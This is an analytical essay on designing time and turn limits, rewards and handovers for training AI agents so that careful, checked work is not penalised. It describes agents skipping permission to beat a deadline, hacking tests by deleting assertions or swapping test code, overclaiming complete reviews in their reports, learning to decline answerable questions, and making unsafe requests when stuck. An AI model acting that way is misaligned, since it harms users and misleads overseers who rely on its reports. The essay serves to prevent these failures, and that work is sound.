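Cost per success is lowest at a budget of 4 dollars, which is also the best budget for someone who values a success at 40 dollars. For someone who values a success at 1,000 dollars, the best budget is 10 dollars. AISI suggests using the budget with the lowest cost per success to estimate ability without overspending. That works for ordinary users, but an attacker with a lot to gain would keep paying well past that point, so a test of dangerous abilities needs a larger budget.

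## Setting limits that do not penalise careful work

To keep careful work worthwhile, a developer needs a limit high enough for careful runs to finish and a reward that doesn't encourage the agent to skip checks. The procedure below covers both, but nobody seems to have tested it as a whole, and some steps are supported only by reasoning.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Give the agent far more room than it needs and measure its careful, successful runs | Tested for benchmarks, reasoned for training |
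| 2. Set a cap that cuts off fewer than 2% of those runs | Used in a benchmark, reasoned for training |
| 3. Stop the clock while the agent waits for people or faulty machines | Reasoned |
| 4. Tell the agent its budget in units it can count | Tested |
| 5. Give required checks their own allowance | Partly tested, on questions to users |
| 6. Score harm separately from speed | Reasoned |
| 7. Let the agent hand over unfinished work, and reward a truthful report | Handover tested without training; rewards tested mostly on question answering |
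| 8. Record why each run ended, and measure again as the agent changes | Common practice, but not compared with alternatives |

### Choosing the cap

In the earlier example of a careful and a quick policy, careful runs averaged 40 turns with a standard deviation of 10. The two policies earned the same reward at a cap of about 48. To cut off fewer than 2% of careful runs, the cap has to be about 61. The average length of a run under a cap is

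mean − standard deviation × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))], where z = (cap − mean) / standard deviation

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the share below z, as before.

| Cap | Careful runs cut off | Average length | Successes per 100 runs | Turns per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 21% | 38.8 turns | 71 | 55 |
| 61 | 1.8% | 39.9 turns | 88 | 45 |

The higher cap adds only about 1.1 turns to the average careful run, or roughly 3%, because most runs finish before reaching either cap. The number of turns used per success also falls, because the trainer discards fewer nearly finished runs.

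Real run lengths have a longer tail than a normal curve. In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) ran three models on 100 software issues with no turn limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 28.5 turns and an average of 39. A quarter of its tasks took 19 turns or fewer, and a quarter took more than 44. A normal curve fitted to the median and quartiles puts the 98th percentile at about 67 turns, while a lognormal curve, which allows for a long tail, puts it at about 104. Counting real runs is therefore safer than adding two standard deviations to the average. With about 150 runs, there is a 95% chance that at least one is longer than the true 98th percentile.

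When setting the cap, the developer should count only runs in which the agent did the checks. If nine in ten of the measured runs came from the quick policy, a cap that cut off 2% of all runs would fall at about 48 turns and cut off a fifth of the careful ones. The developer should also look at hard tasks separately, because if all the overruns come from the hardest tenth of tasks, a 2% overrun rate means the cap cuts off 20% of careful runs on those tasks.

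A time limit based on one agent's runs may not suit another agent. In a one-hour test on scientific code, Geng and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks after ten minutes and Fable 5.1 had solved 25.9%, but Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes. Between 20 and 60 minutes, Astra gained 2 percentage points and Qwen3.8 Max gained 30. A 20-minute limit based on Astra's runs would have removed very few of Astra's successes but most of Qwen's.

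Gao and Peng recommend a much lower cap, at the 75th percentile of run lengths, with a reminder of the remaining turns. In their tests on models that had already been trained, this cut costs by 24% to 68% and hardly changed the share of issues solved. But the same cap could teach a model to rush if it were used during training. In the example above, the 75th percentile of careful runs is about 47 turns, just below the point where the quick policy starts to get more reward.

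### Stopping the clock during waits

If a time limit includes the time an agent spends waiting for permission, asking can make it fail the task. Suppose an agent has 60 minutes, needs 45 for the work, and would have to wait 30 for someone to approve a deletion. It can finish in time only if it deletes the files without asking.

Research on earlier software assistants found the same incentive. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) calculated the best way for an assistant to share decisions with people. When waiting did little harm, the assistant usually did best to hand the decision to whoever would make it best. When the harm from waiting grew quickly, it usually did best to give a person a short time to decide, then take back control and act. Stopping the clock while an agent waits for a person keeps the delay from lowering the agent's reward, though the delay may still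 do harm.

The harness should also stop the clock while a run waits for a busy model server or a sandbox that is slow to start. Tool time is harder to handle, because a slow test that the agent chose to run uses computing power. One option is to count each command as taking the time it would need on an idle machine, much as DeepSeek does when it estimates running time for teams of agents. A separate cap on computing power would stop the agent from starting endless jobs while the clock is off.

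If nobody answers the agent, a long outer time limit can end the run and save the work, but the trainer shouldn't record this as the agent's failure.

No published experiment seems to have trained the same agent both with the clock running during waits and with it paused, so the size of the benefit from pausing is unknown.

### Telling the agent what it has left

Showing an agent its budget is one of the better-tested steps, and the gains from Budget Tracker suggest that it helps. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) adds a count of used commands to every tool result. Without this count, the agents tended to use all 120 commands exploring and submit nothing.

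The unit used to state a limit can affect how well agents work within it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents negotiated poorly against a wall-clock deadline but reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time when the limit was five to nine turns. Counting turns is also easier in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the agents' sense of time. Still, a harness that has to enforce a limit in seconds can give the agent a rough estimate of how many turns remain.

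Gao and Peng also tried starting with a low limit and granting one extension if the agent ran out. This saved another 12% to 24% compared with fixed limits and solved about as many issues or more. The method looks less suitable for training. If the agent doesn't expect the extension, it hurries to meet a limit that isn't final, and if the trainer always grants one, the agent will learn to treat the second limit as the real one.

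### An allowance for checks

A developer can count required checks separately from other work. Suppose ten of the careful policy's 40 turns are required checks, and the spread of run lengths stays the same. If those ten turns didn't count toward the limit, a cap of 45 would cut off 7% of careful runs instead of 31%. The careful policy's expected reward would be 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the quick policy. Unused check turns shouldn't carry over to other work, or the agent could gain turns by skipping checks.

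In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested a budget of this kind for customer-service agents. The agents could ask one to three optional questions per task, not counting identity checks and confirmations that the rules required. Compared with unlimited questions, the budget cut the burden on users by 36% to 73%, and agents kept 86% to 94% of their task reward. The burden score counted every optional question and gave extra weight to those that were unnecessary or hard to read.

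The researchers varied the number of optional questions but not the exemption, so we don't know how much the exemption helped. They needed one because the harness refused further optional questions once an agent had used its budget, and the agent then carried on without an answer. That is tolerable when the question is about shirt sizes, but not when the agent needs permission to close someone's account.

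Penalties can also encourage agents to ask before they act. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a simulated user starts with a patience budget of about 10 points, depending on their personality. A question deducts 2 points, a rejected proposal deducts 4 and looking something up deducts none. If a question would settle the matter, asking uses fewer points on average than guessing whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be rejected.

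An agent can also estimate whether a question is worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) lets agents ask up to ten questions, but only when they estimate that asking is more valuable than acting. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents by sampling several continuations of a task from the same point, some after a question and some without one, and comparing the results. The same comparison could estimate the value of running a test or making a backup. It would undervalue asking for permission, however, because a person who nearly always says yes rarely changes the outcome. Agents should therefore seek required approvals regardless of the estimate.

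The allowance also needs an upper limit. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined what coding agents do after their own tests pass. Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average. These commands made up 42% of the cost of those runs in one harness and 66% in another. In the first harness, the model then submitted its existing patch unchanged 80% to 87% of the time.

Yang and colleagues tried stopping each run once the same patch had passed its tests twice. On new runs in the first harness, this saved 23% of the cost and lowered the share of solved issues by one percentage point, although the test couldn't rule out a loss of more than two. The loss depends on how often the agent would have changed its patch afterwards, and on whether those changes repair more than they break:

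change in success = −(share of runs stopped) × (share of those whose patch would change) × (net repairs per change)

The agent changed its patch after a pass in 40% of stopped runs in the second harness, compared with 10% in the first. Stopping lost 2.8 points in the second harness and 0.3 in the first. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes did more harm than good, so stopping helped. A developer can measure the first two factors from ordinary runs before deciding how much checking to pay for, but needs hidden tests to measure the third.

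### Scoring harm apart from speed

If speed and harm count toward one total, an agent can make up for harm by being fast. With a budget of 20 turns, Linear-Cost deducts 0.025 per turn, so finishing eight turns sooner would offset a deduction of 0.2 for deleting the wrong file. The trainer can prevent this by giving no credit for speed to any run that does harm.

If the cap is tight, a quick policy can outscore a careful one even when every harmful run scores zero. In the example where the careful policy does damage in 0.5% of runs and the quick one in 5%, the careful policy would earn 0.62 and the quick one 0.67 at a cap of 45. Raising the cap to 61 would increase the careful policy's score to 0.88 and leave the quick one's at 0.67.

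A trainer could also set a ceiling on the share of harmful runs and keep raising the penalty while the agent exceeds it, as Dual does for overspending. But the penalty would need a much higher maximum than Dual's, since it has to exceed 1.8 at a cap of 45. Lamb and colleagues warn that if the trainer pools tight and generous budgets, an agent can break the tight ones and make up for it on the generous ones. A single ceiling on harm would have the same weakness, since an agent could stay under it while being reckless with databases if it were harmless everywhere else.

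All this depends on a grader that can detect harm. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one for coding agents that searches each run for five things: guessing passwords, reading protected credentials, deleting assertions from existing tests, skipping existing tests, and using the files that load the tests to swap in different code. It counts attempts even if the system blocks them. A list like this misses whatever its designers didn't think of, but it doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

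### Rewarding a truthful report

An agent that can't finish a task should earn more for saying so than for submitting a rushed wrong answer, but less than for succeeding. The size of this reward matters because it affects which tasks the agent attempts. Suppose a success scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, and the agent knows its chance of success and can report at once that it won't finish. It will then attempt only the tasks where that chance is higher than the reward for reporting. If the reward is 0.5, for example, it will attempt tasks with a 90% or 60% chance of success but not those with a 30% chance.

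| Reward for reporting | Tasks it attempts | Successes per 100 tasks | Wrong answers per 100 tasks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 90% and 60% | 50 | 17 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 90% only | 30 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | None | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The average reward rises from row to row while the agent solves fewer tasks, so a training chart of reward would show improvement even though the agent was learning to give up.

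The incentive is better if the agent tries first and reports only when its work fails its own checks. With a reward of 0.4 for reporting, an agent that catches half of its failures should attempt any task with a success chance above 25%, which includes all three kinds in the table. The reward also encourages checking, because an agent has to find its failures before it can report them.

Even small rewards and penalties can have unintended effects in training. In *EchoSpec* (2026), search agents earned 1 for a correct, supported answer, lost 0.1 for a wrong one and got 0 for declining to answer a question that had an answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the chance of being right is above about 9%. Yet under one common training rule, the agents were declining 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

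That rule divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model declines to answer in seven of eight runs and answers wrongly in the eighth, for a penalty of 0.1. The wrong answer's reward is 0.0875 below the average, and the standard deviation is 0.033, so its advantage is −2.65. A penalty of 10 would give the same advantage. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once answers are this rare, the rule trains a model to answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever penalty the developer chose. Skipping the division, as Mehta and Chen do, avoids this distortion.

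Removing the division doesn't prevent every collapse. Che and colleagues also trained small models without it, on a mix of easy and hard questions where answering everything lost points on average. Within ten updates, the median chance that a 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer an easy question fell from about 100% to under 1%. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. With that signal, it had apparently learned from the hard questions to decline in general, and once it declined almost everything, it produced too few answers to learn otherwise. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

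*KARL* (2026) identifies a related problem in groups where every run either fails or declines. If declining earns even slightly more reward than failing, the runs that decline get a positive advantage. The agent will therefore learn to decline any task it never solves. That may be right for an impossible task, but it also stops the agent from learning one that is merely hard.

Several projects vary the reward by task. In *TIAR* (2026), declining earns 1 − 2p, where p is the model's estimated chance of success, so it earns 0.5 if p is 25% and −0.5 if p is 75%. But on tasks the model always fails, declining earns as much as succeeding would. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also ties the reward to estimated ability, but it sets a minimum estimate for hard questions and cuts the reward when declining becomes too common.

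A fixed reward for stopping early may be a poor way to control how often a model stops. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats the reward as an adjustable setting for this. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained models with different rewards for declining, in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, the share of questions the models answered barely changed. They got better results by training the model only for accuracy and having separate software withhold low-confidence answers. At the same share of questions answered, the average error rate was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than with three methods that trained the model to decline.

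### Separating the report from the work

These results suggest that the trainer should score the work and the report separately. Che and colleagues have the model always answer and also state its confidence c, between 0 and 1. With Y as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The last term is highest on average when c matches the real chance of being right. The weight α has to be above 1. Without the first term, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence scores 1. With α = 2, the first model scores 1.39 and the second still scores 1. In training, the small model's coverage rose from 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy also rose.

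OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a similar separation. After its main answer, the model writes a second output that the trainer judges only on honesty. Admitting to a broken instruction or a hacked test raises the reward for that output and doesn't lower the reward for the main answer. OpenAI expects this to work because telling the truth is easier than constructing an elaborate lie. For an agent short of time, the trainer would separately grade whatever work exists and the agent's account of what is missing. The agent couldn't raise its score for the work by giving up, so the table above would no longer apply. Extending the method to time limits is an extrapolation, since most of the evidence comes from short answers rather than long runs.

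The trainer also has to check the agent's report against the record of the run. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted easily in their context. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The researchers detected these gaps by comparing the files named in the task with the text that had reached the agent. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a grader that credits a claim without checking the records rewards the report instead of the work.

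### Handing over when the agent is stuck

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of giving agents a proper way to hand over a task. They took solvable coding tasks and broke the environment, for example by making the source folder read-only. They allowed 80 steps, which was enough for 98.5% of runs on intact or recoverable tasks. When only outside help could fix the problem, agents had seen enough to tell that they needed it after an average of 7.5 steps.

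In the basic version, agents could already finish and mark their work as unverified. The other version added a tool that sent a request to a person and ended the run, and instructions on when to use it.

| Runs that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Calls after the problem was clear | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Made an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

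This is one of the easiest steps in the procedure because the agents needed no retraining. It worked much less well for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which requested help in only 19.7% of these runs. For that model, the researchers added a monitor that detected the pattern of errors and suggested a review. In a separate test, where the harness repaired the environment after each accepted request, the monitor raised the share of blocked tasks solved from 7.6% to 21.8%.

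The tool also made a few agents give up too soon. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over an empty patch when a retry would have worked. Agents nearly always named the obstacle in their requests, but 35.7% of the requests left out part of what the agent had done or checked.

A harness could reserve a few turns after the normal budget ends, when the agent may save its work and write a handover report but not make new edits. The report should list what is finished, what remains, what the agent has checked and what help it needs. Reserved turns would let an agent use its whole working budget and still have time for the handover, though nobody seems to have tested them separately.

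### What higher limits cost

Raising the cap on turns lengthens careful runs only a little, but it lengthens stuck runs more because they always continue until they reach the cap. Raising it from 48 to 61 turns makes the average run about 6% longer if 10% of runs are stuck, and about 11% longer if 30% are. The cost can grow faster than the number of turns, because the model usually rereads the whole history at every turn. A stuck run of 61 turns reads about 61% more text than one of 48, although caching reduces the price.

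Stopping a run when the model predicts failure, as Lin and colleagues tested, reduces this waste without lowering the cap for every run. A separate spending limit can reduce other waste. *CodeClash* (2025) ends an editing session after 30 turns or one dollar of spending, partly to discourage agents from loading whole files into their context.

More turns also give a stuck agent more chances to do harm. If the chance of harm is 0.5% per turn (an invented figure), the higher cap raises the risk over the whole run from 21% to 26%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, every unsafe request on tasks that needed outside help came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

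### Containing an agent without teaching it to rush

A developer can keep a limit for containment and remove most of its effect on training. The harness enforces the limit on every run, and the trainer decides what the agent learns according to why the run ended. Geng and colleagues' records already keep the reason for each failure. A fuller version might look like this:

| How the run ended | What the trainer does |
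|---|---|
| The agent submitted its work | Grades the work |
| The agent said it couldn't finish | Grades the work and checks the report |
| The budget ran out | Masks the run but keeps it in the group average, or gives partial credit |
| Nobody answered a question | Masks the run |
| A machine failed | Masks the run, unless the agent caused the failure |
| A monitor stopped a harmful action | Penalises the action, whatever the length of the run |

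A masked limit still favours runs that fit under it, but less so as the limit rises. With a cap of 61 and masked runs kept in the average, the pressure on careful runs to finish would be about 2% of its full strength. Lamb and colleagues kept the two kinds of limit separate in their turn-based training by setting an outer limit above the stated budgets.

When an agent loops or uses up a machine's memory, the harness has to stop it quickly. If the trainer then masks the run, the agent never learns to avoid the behaviour. If the trainer instead penalises every stopped run, the agent learns to avoid long runs as well. Penalising only the specific action avoids both problems, but often a monitor can't identify that action.

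When an environment is so dangerous that every extra minute matters, a limit short enough to be safe may be too short for careful work. Pausing the sandbox for a person to review would contain the agent without deciding the run's outcome, since the run could resume with the same time remaining. If nobody is available to review it, the developer can remove the dangerous permissions without shortening the time limit, or split the task into shorter ones with a saved handover between them.
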